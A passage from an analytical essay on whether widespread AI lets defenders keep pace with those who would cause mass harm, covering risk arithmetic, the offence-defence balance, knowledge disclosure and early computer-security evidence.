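LeCun's own comparisons have the same weakness. He told TIME that good AIs would take down bad ones as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone had powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons. But American society survives this largely because a gunman can kill only so many people before the police arrive. If he could kill a million, it would matter much less that the police outnumbered him. Similarly, a spam filter that catches 99.9 per cent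 of junk is excellent because each message that gets through wastes only a few seconds of somebody's time.

LeCun has since left Meta, but he hasn't changed his mind. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) reproduces in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he called the dangers of misuse "very widely overstated" and compared restricting AI to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century. This doesn't show that good users offset bad ones, though it may be a good argument about the harm restrictions do.

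### Why a cure does not cancel an extinction

Harris called Persson and Savulescu's claim that it is easier to harm than to help "manifestly absurd." His counterexamples included Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who stopped a terrorist attack, and the smallpox vaccine, which has permanently prevented an enormous number of deaths.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that most people will never be in Schuringa's position. People can save many lives only when many are in danger and they have a way to remove the danger, whereas a killer doesn't have to wait for such circumstances. Eradicating smallpox took the World Health Organization ten years and required reaching every country, including the worst governed. Spreading the disease would take less time and much less medical knowledge. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which stands only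 while nearly all the cards are in place and falls when someone removes one.

They also consider charity, estimating that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most effective aid agencies. But this is possible only because the world is very unequal and other people have already built the agencies. For a fair comparison, they say, we should imagine equally efficient agencies for killing people.

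All this seems right about quick acts by one person but is less convincing over decades. Persson and Savulescu (2024) claim in *On the prospects of longtermism* that technology has produced nothing that could do as much good as weapons of mass destruction could do harm. Yet by their own figures, smallpox killed 300 million people in the last century, and a vaccine ended it. Someone who invents a better vaccine or crop today could easily help more people than any lone murderer has harmed.

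Whether good deeds make up for bad ones depends on how bad the worst ones are. Suppose a biologist uses AI to find a cure that saves ten million lives a year. If someone else uses AI to kill a thousand people, the world is far better off overall, though the victims are not. But if 20 years later someone releases a pathogen that kills everyone, the 200 million people the cure has saved die too, and the cure saves no one after that.

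Persson and Savulescu use the term "Ultimate Harm" for an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. They point out that no act could provide an ultimate benefit, meaning a guarantee that worthwhile life continues for ever. Harris argued that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, a good person can save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu answer that this saves the world only until the next madman. Harris himself writes that "There is no such thing as *ensuring* safety".

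If the chance of ruin is the same every year, civilisation lasts on average for one divided by that chance, which is 10,000 years at a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and 100 years at one in 100. The total good civilisation can expect is that number of years multiplied by the good done each year, so if AI doubles the yearly good, that makes up for a doubling of the yearly risk. If the risk rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, AI would have to make each year a hundred times better to make up for it.

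Optimists can reply that capable people also reduce dangers that have nothing to do with malice. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* reports the philosopher Allen Buchanan's argument that enhancing some people would benefit everyone else, for instance by speeding up science and helping the world deal with pandemics and climate change. If AI reduced other risks of ruin by more than it added through misuse, the world would be safer overall. But AI couldn't reduce the total risk much by preventing natural disasters alone. Our species has survived them for some 200,000 years, so the yearly chance that one of them wipes us out is probably below about one in 70,000. Most of the reduction would have to come from dangers that people create, such as war between great powers.

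### The arithmetic of many hands

The earlier formula counted attackers at a single moment. To see how the risk builds up over time, let *N* now be the number of people who are able to attempt mass harm, *p* the chance that any one of them attempts it in a given year, *q* the interception rate (the earlier *r*), and *T* the number of years. If people act independently, the expected number of successful attacks is *N* × *p* × (1 − *q*) × *T*, and the chance of at least one is

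1 − exp(−*N* × *p* × (1 − *q*) × *T*).

A group of ten million capable people, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of making an attempt in any year, would be very peaceful, averaging one attempt a century. Yet without any defences, the chance that at least one of them succeeds would be about 39 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over a century.

The table holds *p* at one in a billion and varies the number of capable people. The last column gives the interception rate that keeps the risk over a century at about 1 per cent.

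| Capable people | Risk over 50 years, no defence | Risk over 100 years, no defence | Interception rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 1% | none |
| 1 million | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 million | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 100 million | 99% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | almost certain | almost certain | 99.99% |

The number of good people doesn't appear in the formula, so adding another billion of them changes the risk only if some of them stop attacks, which raises *q*, or talk people out of attacking, which lowers *p*. If the number of capable people rises a hundredfold, from ten million to a billion, the share of attacks that succeed has to fall a hundredfold, from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, to keep the risk the same.

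LeCun's argument holds only if the share of attacks that succeed falls at least as fast as the number of capable people grows. Perhaps it will, since AI helps defenders too, but that depends on how attack and defence work in each field, not on how many people are on each side. A lead over attackers helps only if defenders use the time to prepare, because attackers who are always two years behind still get every dangerous ability two years late.

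In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a distinction that helps explain why large numbers of good people are much more useful for some purposes than for others. Some kinds of protection depend on the weakest link. If everyone on a low-lying island builds a piece of the sea wall, whether the island floods depends on the lowest piece. Other kinds depend on the best shot. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, only one has to hit it.

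Finding a cure is a best-shot problem, because one successful team is enough for everybody. Ten times as many capable researchers should find more cures, even if most of them fail. Getting every capable person to refrain from mass harm is a weakest-link problem, and it becomes harder with each additional capable person. Good people can offset this if their best solution protects everyone, as a missile defence might, but often it doesn't. For example, the smallpox vaccine had to be invented only once, but the eradication campaign could have failed in any one country.

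The physician John Sotos published a similar model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), while trying to explain why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. In his model, *E* is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and *P* is the yearly chance that each of them does it. The chance that civilisation survives *y* years is then (1 − *P*) raised to the power *E* × *y*. When *P* is small, this is almost the same as the formula above with interception left out, since Sotos counts good defences as reducing *E*. Civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of ending within about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years.

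Sotos thinks *E*, the number of people able to end civilisation, is about two today: the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. They had more than 1.5 million authors, almost 180,000 of whom had written at least five of the papers. If a new discovery allowed 10,000 people to end civilisation, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing it in a given year, civilisation's median survival time would be about 700 years, but the risk of its ending would reach 1 per cent after ten years. If the number of capable people grew by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about 190.

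Writing five papers on genetics doesn't enable anyone to end civilisation, and Sotos doesn't claim it does. He assumes the weapon always works, and his values for *P* are guesses. The model is more useful for showing how quickly the risk grows with the number of capable people than for predicting when civilisation will end.

### Skill and restraint

So far, few people have been capable of mass harm, mostly because it is hard to do. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that this would change. The weapons of the twentieth century needed rare materials, secret information or large facilities, he observed, but he expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need only knowledge. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that, unlike a bomb, which "is blown up only once", the products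 of these technologies might copy themselves, so one machine or organism could become many.

Joy thought such attacks were already possible, but a quarter of a century later nobody has carried one out on the scale he feared, so he was at least early. Amodei, who read the essay when it came out, thinks Joy was too pessimistic in wanting to give up whole areas of technology. But he thinks the danger has been slow to arrive because much of what an attacker needs is practical know-how that isn't written down. A patient expert could talk someone through it over weeks, the way technical support helps a customer fix a computer, and so could a sufficiently good AI.

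The three cases that Amodei cites each lacked something different. Kaczynski had the motive, a brilliant mind and the patience for a 17-year campaign, but he lacked the expertise to kill on a large scale. His bombs killed three people, and another bomb badly injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. "We’re lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist", Joy writes. An AI that knows every subject would remove that kind of luck by supplying the missing expertise.

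If the investigators were right, Ivins, the biodefence researcher, had the relevant skill and used it to send the anthrax letters, which killed five people. But anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, and it isn't clear that he wanted to kill on a large scale. His case is weak evidence about how many experts would attempt mass harm, though it shows that a career and a security clearance don't guarantee restraint.

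Aum Shinrikyo had motive, recruits and plenty of money. According to Nielsen, the cult bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Its members expected to be among the few to survive the apocalypse. One of them, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University, and Amodei reports that he tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but lacked the expertise and resources. If a cult with a trained virologist couldn't produce them, the difficulty of doing so must have protected the public from many less able people.

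Amodei claims that skill and murderous intent rarely go together. Some studies find that terrorists are relatively well educated, but he says we should expect this because only able people manage hard attacks, even if most people who would like to attack are less able. If he is right, AI would bring in a new group of less able attackers, like those who already commit crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings.

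#### Would they bother?

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few of these people would choose such a project or finish it. Most lone killers are disturbed. A biological attack could easily infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at the people he hates, and doesn't fit the military fantasies that many killers have. It would also take months of careful work, and they probably lack the patience for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing Amodei's essay on his blog thezvi, sums up the objection as "People Don't Do Things". Would-be attackers are rare and mostly incompetent, or the world would already look very different.

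LeCun adds that instructions are not enough. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that even 50 experienced engineers with exact plans would blow up a dozen rocket engines before one worked. He thinks the same is true of weapons, and in 2024 he said that AI models gave no more help than a search engine. Later evidence counts against the second claim. By mid-2025, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas.

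Amodei accepts much of the objection about motives, and he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he calls reluctance "very flimsy protection to rely on". Disturbed people's motives can change without warning, and ideological terrorists can be extremely patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Someone who simply wants to kill as many people as possible will probably turn up eventually, and even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". Mowshowitz adds that the damage from such attacks follows a power law, so the largest few do most of the harm. A long run of feeble attempts is therefore weak evidence of how bad the first competent one would be.

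Suppose the objection is right, and laziness, fear and fantasy make people a hundred times less likely to try, so that *p* is one in 100 billion. With ten million capable people and no defences, the formula then gives a risk over 50 years of about 0.5 per cent, down from 39 per cent. But if the technology spreads to a billion people, the risk returns to 39 per cent. AI might also weaken people's reluctance, because users need less patience when it does more of the work on its own.

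### How much anyone knows about *p*

Nobody has measured *p*. Bostrom's one in a million is a guess about the share of people who would make an attempt, not the number of attempts per person per year. If each of those people made one attempt, and the attempts were spread evenly over 50 years of adult life, *p* would be one in 50 million, which is 20 times the figure in the table. Among ten million capable people, there would then be one attempt every five years on average.

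A peaceful record can't settle the matter soon enough to be useful. If nobody in a group attempts mass harm, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the yearly rate per person is below three divided by the number of person-years. Suppose 10,000 people had been able to cause a deadly pandemic for 30 years and none had tried. That would show only that *p* is probably below one in 100,000. To show that it is below one in a billion, ten million capable people would have to go 300 years without an attempt. If Amodei is right that specialists are unusually restrained, the people who can cause a pandemic now are also a poor guide to how the rest of the population would behave.

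The formula also assumes that people act independently and that *p* stays the same, and both assumptions are doubtful. Members of a cult plan together. Amodei notes that killers also copy each other. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and often imitated famous ones. In the 1990s and 2000s, mass shootings became more common and serial killings less so, although no new technology explains the change. If people began copying biological attacks, *p* could rise for thousands of them in the same month.

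This may make the formula either overstate or understate the risk. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody ever wants to attack, and a 10 per cent chance that fashion or ideology pushes *p* up to one in 100 million. The average is still one in a billion, but the chance of at least one attack, for ten million people over 50 years, is about 10 per cent instead of 39, because the attacks are concentrated in the unlikely case. In that case, however, defenders would face several attacks at once or in quick succession, and a system that stops 99 per cent of isolated attempts might do much worse.

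Differences between people raise the risk. Sotos points out that if one capable person is certain to act, it doesn't help that everyone else is peaceful. An average hides such people, and some would probably acquire the skill because they wanted to use it. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris admits that one bad man may well be able to spoil things for everyone, but adds that accidents and negligence can also do terrible harm, as at Chernobyl. That is a fair point against relying on moral enhancement, but it is no reason to worry less about how many people hold such powers, since accidents also become more likely as more people handle dangerous tools.

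### When every AI obeys

LeCun thinks AI won't escape human control, because people will build it to be subservient. Nielsen replies that an entirely obedient system could still do enormous damage if it obeyed Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo. He worries about how much power an AI gives to whoever directs it, which obedience doesn't reduce. In the formula, an AI that did exactly what each user asked would raise *N* at least as much as one that sometimes disobeyed, and probably more, because it would be a better tool.

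For this reason, Nielsen is critical of much work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred", he writes. Alignment research makes AI products more useful and easier to sell, which attracts money and speeds up development. His example is a training method, developed with the help of researchers concerned with safety, that uses people's ratings of a chatbot's answers to improve its behaviour. The method contributed to the success of ChatGPT, which set off a race between companies.

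One could object that alignment doesn't have to mean obedience. Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses to help a murderer reduces the number of capable bad people. Nielsen answers that refusals are unstable, because people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal, armed forces will want models without such limits, and the methods for building a safe model also help in building an unsafe one. He concludes that as long as several groups can build powerful AI, some will build versions that help with almost anything. This is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone, but a weaker reason to think they achieve nothing, because refusals that stop most careless or impatient people still reduce the number who can attack.

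Nielsen also doubts that it is enough to watch the few people who want to destroy the world. Many more want power over others, and he cites colonial governments that destroyed indigenous peoples, often out of indifference rather than malice. Persson and Savulescu make a related point in reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who is hopeful about the future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. They agree with him about motives. But they argue that people who only want wealth or security for their own side may still start a war with nuclear or biological weapons, and that the lack of malice would not reduce the harm to the victims.

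## What decides whether defence can keep pace with attack?

As more people become able to attempt mass harm, defenders have to stop a larger share of attempts to keep the risk steady. Whether they can afford to depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of an attack compared with the cost of stopping it, for a given attacker, defender and aim. The idea comes from the study of war between states, and not all of it applies to a cult or a lone murderer.

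### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) argued that countries that would all be content with their present borders still arm against each other because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and a navy of that size could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended.

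How bad this dilemma gets depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage. Jervis splits this into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces it already has, it is better off striking first or waiting. When defence is cheaper, arms races tend to die down, because each side can answer an increase with a smaller one. When it is better to strike first, a crisis can start a war that neither side wanted.

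Beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can be as dangerous as the balance itself. In 1914 trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but both sides thought that whoever moved first could win quickly. Jervis thinks that if the generals had known how strong the defence was, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes and builds on this definition. A balance of 3:1 means that the attacker has to spend three dollars for each of the defender's, so the situation is defence-dominant. At 1:2 the attacker spends half as much as the defender, and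 the situation is offence-dominant. Replacing "take territory" with the attacker's goal extends the definition to hacking or terrorism.

### Why there is no single balance

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* (2026), an essay from The Course Correct, argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on whom a country attacks and what it wants. People often talk instead as if a technology, or even a whole era, had one balance. The essay's example has three imaginary countries, one on open plains, one in the mountains and one on a long coast. If the plains country wants half of the mountain country's territory, the balance is 3:1, because mountains are hard to attack. If it wants all the territory, the balance is 1:1, because the mountain country has too few people to defend everything. Against the exposed coastal country, the balance is 1:2.

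The balance also depends on who attacks whom. Suppose the mountain country has built its forces entirely for attack and the plains are easy to invade, so that the balance is 1:6 when the mountain country is the attacker. The essay multiplies the two ratios to get a "compound" balance:

3:1 × 1:6 = 3:6 = 1:2.

The result is below one, so both countries prefer attack. Each gets twice as much for its money from attack as from defence, even though the plains country's attacks are expensive. Each dollar the plains country spends on attack forces the mountain country to spend about 33 cents on defence, while each dollar it spends on defence offsets only about 17 cents of the mountain country's attack. Each dollar the mountain country spends on attack forces the plains country to spend six dollars on defence, while each dollar it spends on defence offsets three dollars of the plains country's attack.

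Two countries afraid of each other would therefore both buy offensive weapons, even if neither had a reason to fight. The plains country could prevent this by fortifying its borders until the balance against an invasion from the mountains rose from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance would then be 3:1, and both countries would prefer defence.

But the coastal country has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon, which it has never used because the disease would spread back across the border. The new walls reduce that risk, so by protecting itself against one enemy, the plains country has emboldened another. If the balance with the coastal country is now 1:50, the geometric mean of the two compound balances is √(3 × 0.02), or roughly 1:4, which is worse than before the walls. The essay grants that nobody knows the right way to combine balances, and that the walls might not matter if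 people still crossed the border. The story is contrived, but missile defence raises a similar worry, because a country that thinks it can shoot down the enemy's reply is less deterred from striking first.

Even between two states, a small shift towards defence isn't always an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a middling one, because they then need large armies to deter attack and the wars that happen are big. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but wars are shorter and use fewer resources. That is little benefit if such an attack could kill millions of people.

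Corsi, Kilian and Mallah argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They list six things that shape the outcome: what the system can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the society around it. They suspect that attackers often have a natural advantage, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Their list is a guide to what one would need to know, but it includes no measurements.

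A cult that wants to kill as many people as possible has no territory to protect, so the only balance between attack and defence that matters is the one with the cult as attacker. The essay accepts that for lone terrorists it makes sense to treat everyone else as the defender. A group is also much harder to deter when it has nothing to protect.

### When both sides get better at once

AI will probably help attackers and defenders alike. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main point is that the balance between them can change with the amount each side invests, so doubling both sides' resources could still shift it.

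They give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border is of little use, because the attacker will go round it, so doubling the spending to wall the whole border far more than doubles the protection. Partly to save money, France didn't extend the Maginot Line, its chain of forts, along the Belgian border, and this let German forces get past it in 1940. If both sides had had twice the money, France might have done better.

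Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a simple model of an invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and has to spread its troops along the front, while the attacker can concentrate. When armies are small, adding troops to both helps the attacker, who can break through with a larger force. But only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place. Once the defender has nearly that many everywhere, the attacker can no longer outnumber it by much, and further growth helps the defender. The Normandy landings of 1944 succeeded partly because the Allies deceived the Germans into guarding many possible landing places. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have held every plausible beach more easily.

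Their second model is about software flaws, which matter to both sides because a defender who finds one can fix it and an attacker who finds one can use it. Let *N* be the number of flaws, and let *A* and *D* be the attacker's and defender's efforts, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can expect to end up with

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*

flaws that the defender has missed. The first part is how many flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender doesn't.

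If a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *x*, the attacker finds 100 × *x* flaws on average. The defender misses a share 1 − *x* of those, which leaves an average of 100 × *x* × (1 − *x*) for the attacker to use. The last column of the table shows the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw.

| Share each side finds (*x*) | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
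|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | almost certain |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% |

At first, better tools on both sides help the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, who has fewer left to miss. This is probably the best theoretical reason to hope that AI will eventually make computers safer. But the last column shows that if the attacker needs only one flaw, defenders who find 99 per cent of them still lose more often than not. They have to find nearly all of them before the risk becomes small.

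The defender can keep pace without finding as many flaws as the attacker. If there are 100 flaws, and the attacker finds a share *a* and the defender independently finds a share *d*, the attacker can use 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) of them. When the defender finds 90 per cent, even an attacker who finds every flaw can use only ten. The defender also benefits if both sides use similar tools and so find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools might have this effect, which could offset some of the attacker's early gains.

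They identify four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- Fully protecting any one point makes an attack there nearly useless.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence seems to fail the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. If the enemy fires ten missiles, one hits on average, and if it fires 1,000, 100 do. The ship can't solve this by firing ever more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. So adding weapons on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might do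 better than interceptors, since they can hover, coordinate and each stop several attackers, but they aren't confident.

### What breaks the hopeful pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but real software changes all the time. If defenders have found 99 of a program's 100 flaws and an update then adds 100 more, they are back near the top of the table for the new ones. Once each side has found half of these, the attacker has another 25 to use. To stay ahead, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them, or check new code before anyone uses it.

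Finding a flaw is also different from fixing it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for a flaw as a race in which the attacker and the defender each finish at some rate. A separate rate describes how quickly the defender repairs the damage if the attacker wins. In such a race, the attacker's chance of winning is the attacker's rate divided by the sum of the attacker's and defender's rates. If the attacker takes 30 days on average and the defender takes 10 to find and fix the flaw, the attacker wins a quarter of the time.

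If AI makes both the attacker and the defender ten times faster, the attacker still wins a quarter of the time. But suppose most of the defender's ten days are spent testing the fix and getting people to install it, which AI doesn't speed up. The attacker now takes three days and the defender still takes about ten, so the attacker wins 77 per cent of the time. Better tools for finding flaws can therefore leave defenders worse off when repairs remain slow.

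Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is named after the value that a defender's AI loses as the attacker's AI adjusts to it. The attacker works on evading detection if the defender is good at detecting intruders, or sets off more alarms than anyone can sort if the defender is good at telling real alarms from false ones. The simple model leaves out this adaptation because flaws in a program don't change in response to being searched for.

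Some organisations barely defend themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the scaling result is relevant only if organisations invest in defence. In the flaw example, an organisation that never installs fixes has *d* = 0, so the attacker can use every flaw it finds, and better tools only increase the number of usable flaws. Even if the best-protected companies become almost impossible to hack, many hospitals and town councils could become easier to hack than ever.

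The pattern looks weakest where the target is a human body. Once programmers know about a software flaw, they usually fix it, and the fix can reach millions of computers overnight. After a dangerous virus is identified, someone still has to develop a vaccine or drug, test it, make it and get it to people, and for some viruses this may take decades or never succeed. Covering every point in advance would require protection against every pathogen that somebody could make, and nobody knows how many that is. Defences that work on many pathogens, such as clean air, avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on knowing which one is coming. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, so their result doesn't cover them.

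### When does publishing knowledge help the defender?

Researchers who find a weakness should usually tell people about it if knowing about it is enough to fix it, but otherwise telling people may mostly help attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines which of these is the case. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay used arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw normally warn the software's maker and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think those arguments are often right about software but don't automatically apply elsewhere.

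How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have found the knowledge themselves or got it from each other anyway, and on whether they can understand and use it. It therefore most helps those who can apply the knowledge but are not able enough to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

The benefit to defenders also depends on whether they already knew. If they didn't, it depends on how many more people will now look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread. Knowledge that helps one side can help the other too. For example, a published system for detecting AI-written propaganda helps a propagandist learn to evade it.

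Software flaws do well on nearly all these counts. Programmers can often fix them within weeks, the fix solves the problem completely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such flaws on their own, so keeping them secret helps less. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way for anyone with a key to one room in a large building to work out the master key that opened every door. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though publishing was normal in computer security, the field he came from.

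Nuclear engineering is the extreme case of knowledge that helps attack more than defence. If scientists in the 1960s had published how to enrich uranium, India and Pakistan would have been better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own, because the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a shelter. Research on how to make dangerous viruses can also have this problem, since some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

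Shevlane and Dafoe place AI research somewhere between software and these cases. Many misuses of AI exploit habits that people have good reasons to keep. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and the fix would be for everyone to stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on comparisons of examples rather than measurements, and they left out the other benefits of open research, which are large.

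More capable AI probably changes the Goldilocks zone at both ends. At the lower end, someone who couldn't have followed a technical paper in 2020 may now be able to have an AI explain it and help apply it, so publishing it helps more people than it used to. At the upper end, an able attacker with a good AI may rediscover a paper's result without reading it, so keeping the paper secret achieves less. Which effect is larger will depend on the field, but the first matters more for the fear that AI will give dangerous skills to people who have never had them.

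### Does the balance ever really change?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks history counts against the worry that defence will fall behind attack. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, and lone criminals now carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had produced by then. Yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in hacking, and viruses and ransomware remain a nuisance that the internet economy can bear, although someone in the 1970s who foresaw such cheap computing might have predicted the end of secure computing. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly what one would expect from economic growth and the rising share of the economy that is online. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, without any noticeable change in biological attacks.

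Tabarrok's longest series is the share of the world's population that died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. It fluctuates a lot but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has to show why.

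*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* adds an economic reason for stability, which is that the owner of a more valuable target can afford to spend more on protecting it. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but they didn't lead to a wave of assassinations, because the Secret Service bought armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any defence that works and costs less than the carrier.

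This is a good correction to forecasts in which only attackers improve. But it assumes that an affordable defence exists and that defenders get the chance to adopt it. The Secret Service could learn from each assassination because there was always another president to protect. One commenter on the essay similarly argues that defenders can restore the balance after a slow change but may not survive a fast one.

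*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, objects that deaths in war don't measure the balance. The death toll can be enormous even when defence is strong, as in the trenches of the First World War. Historians whom Jervis quotes describe large swings in the balance. Fortresses had the advantage in Europe from the twelfth century to the late thirteenth, guns overcame them from the end of the fifteenth, and fortifications recovered in the seventeenth. Even if these swings cancelled out in the end, as Tabarrok could answer, the reply points out that many societies were conquered or wiped out while the other side had a temporary advantage, and they did not recover when that advantage ended.

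The reply also looks at the worst wars instead of the average. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people alive, but several did in each century afterwards. One commenter notes that this may partly reflect the growing size of wars, since the English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the British population but barely showed in the world's total. Still, the worst cases matter most for mass harm, and the graph is less reassuring about them than about the average.

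Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Tabarrok's argument. By 1978, according to Jervis, most experts agreed that defence against a nuclear attack was impossible. He called this "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence", because each side could still destroy the other after being hit. Bombs had gained an enormous advantage over protection against them, yet the years after 1945 look peaceful on Tabarrok's graph because nobody who had the bombs chose to start a nuclear war. The graph measures killing, which depends on what people wanted and feared as well as on what they could do.

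Deterrence works on governments that have cities to lose. It wouldn't have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, whose members expected the world to end, and it can't deter an attacker nobody can identify. Tabarrok's own explanation for stability also fails for someone who wants everyone to die, because that person doesn't have to defend anything afterwards. Humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far partly because few actors have them, so the record since 1945 is poor evidence that it would survive a weapon millions of people could make.

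The historical record is also biased because only survivors can study it. If a new weapon had killed everyone in 1700, nobody would be drawing graphs of war deaths today. Suppose there were 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 dangerous ones, and new technology had a 50 per cent chance of killing everybody on each dangerous planet in each century. After five centuries, about 31 of the dangerous planets would still have inhabitants, and their historians would find no extinction in their records, just like historians on the safe planets.

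One answer is that a surviving historian is still much more likely to live on a safe planet, because more of those are left. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may reason this way. The problem also arises only for disasters that kill almost everyone. If cheap computers or cheap genome sequencing had regularly led to attacks that killed a million people, plenty of survivors would have been left to record them. The absence of such attacks is therefore evidence that those technologies did not shift the balance far towards attack at the skill levels people had then.

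## What has AI done to attack and defence in computer security?

Computer security is the first field in which attackers and defenders both have strong AI, mostly for commercial reasons. Companies train their models to write software because customers pay for it, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the same skill is useful for finding and exploiting bugs. Hacking also requires only a laptop, whereas making a biological weapon requires a laboratory.

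No AI-assisted hack so far has come close to causing mass harm, though one might, because hospitals and power grids run on software. Computer security is useful to this report mainly as an early test of whether defenders keep up with attackers when both are improving.

### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

Somebody finds a flaw in a program and tells its maker, which is called disclosure. The maker writes a repair, or patch, which everyone who uses the program has to install. Later versions bring new flaws. Attackers can use a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about (a "zero-day"). They can also wait for the patch, study it to find the flaw, and attack people who haven't installed it.

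Long before AI, attackers did well by waiting for a patch and then targeting computers that hadn't installed it. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives estimates of 3 to 16 million infected computers. The worm spread between them without anyone steering it, so attacks at machine speed are older than AI. But the people behind WannaCry hadn't done the hardest part themselves. They used a leaked method that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. AI can now do a lot of that preparation in hours.

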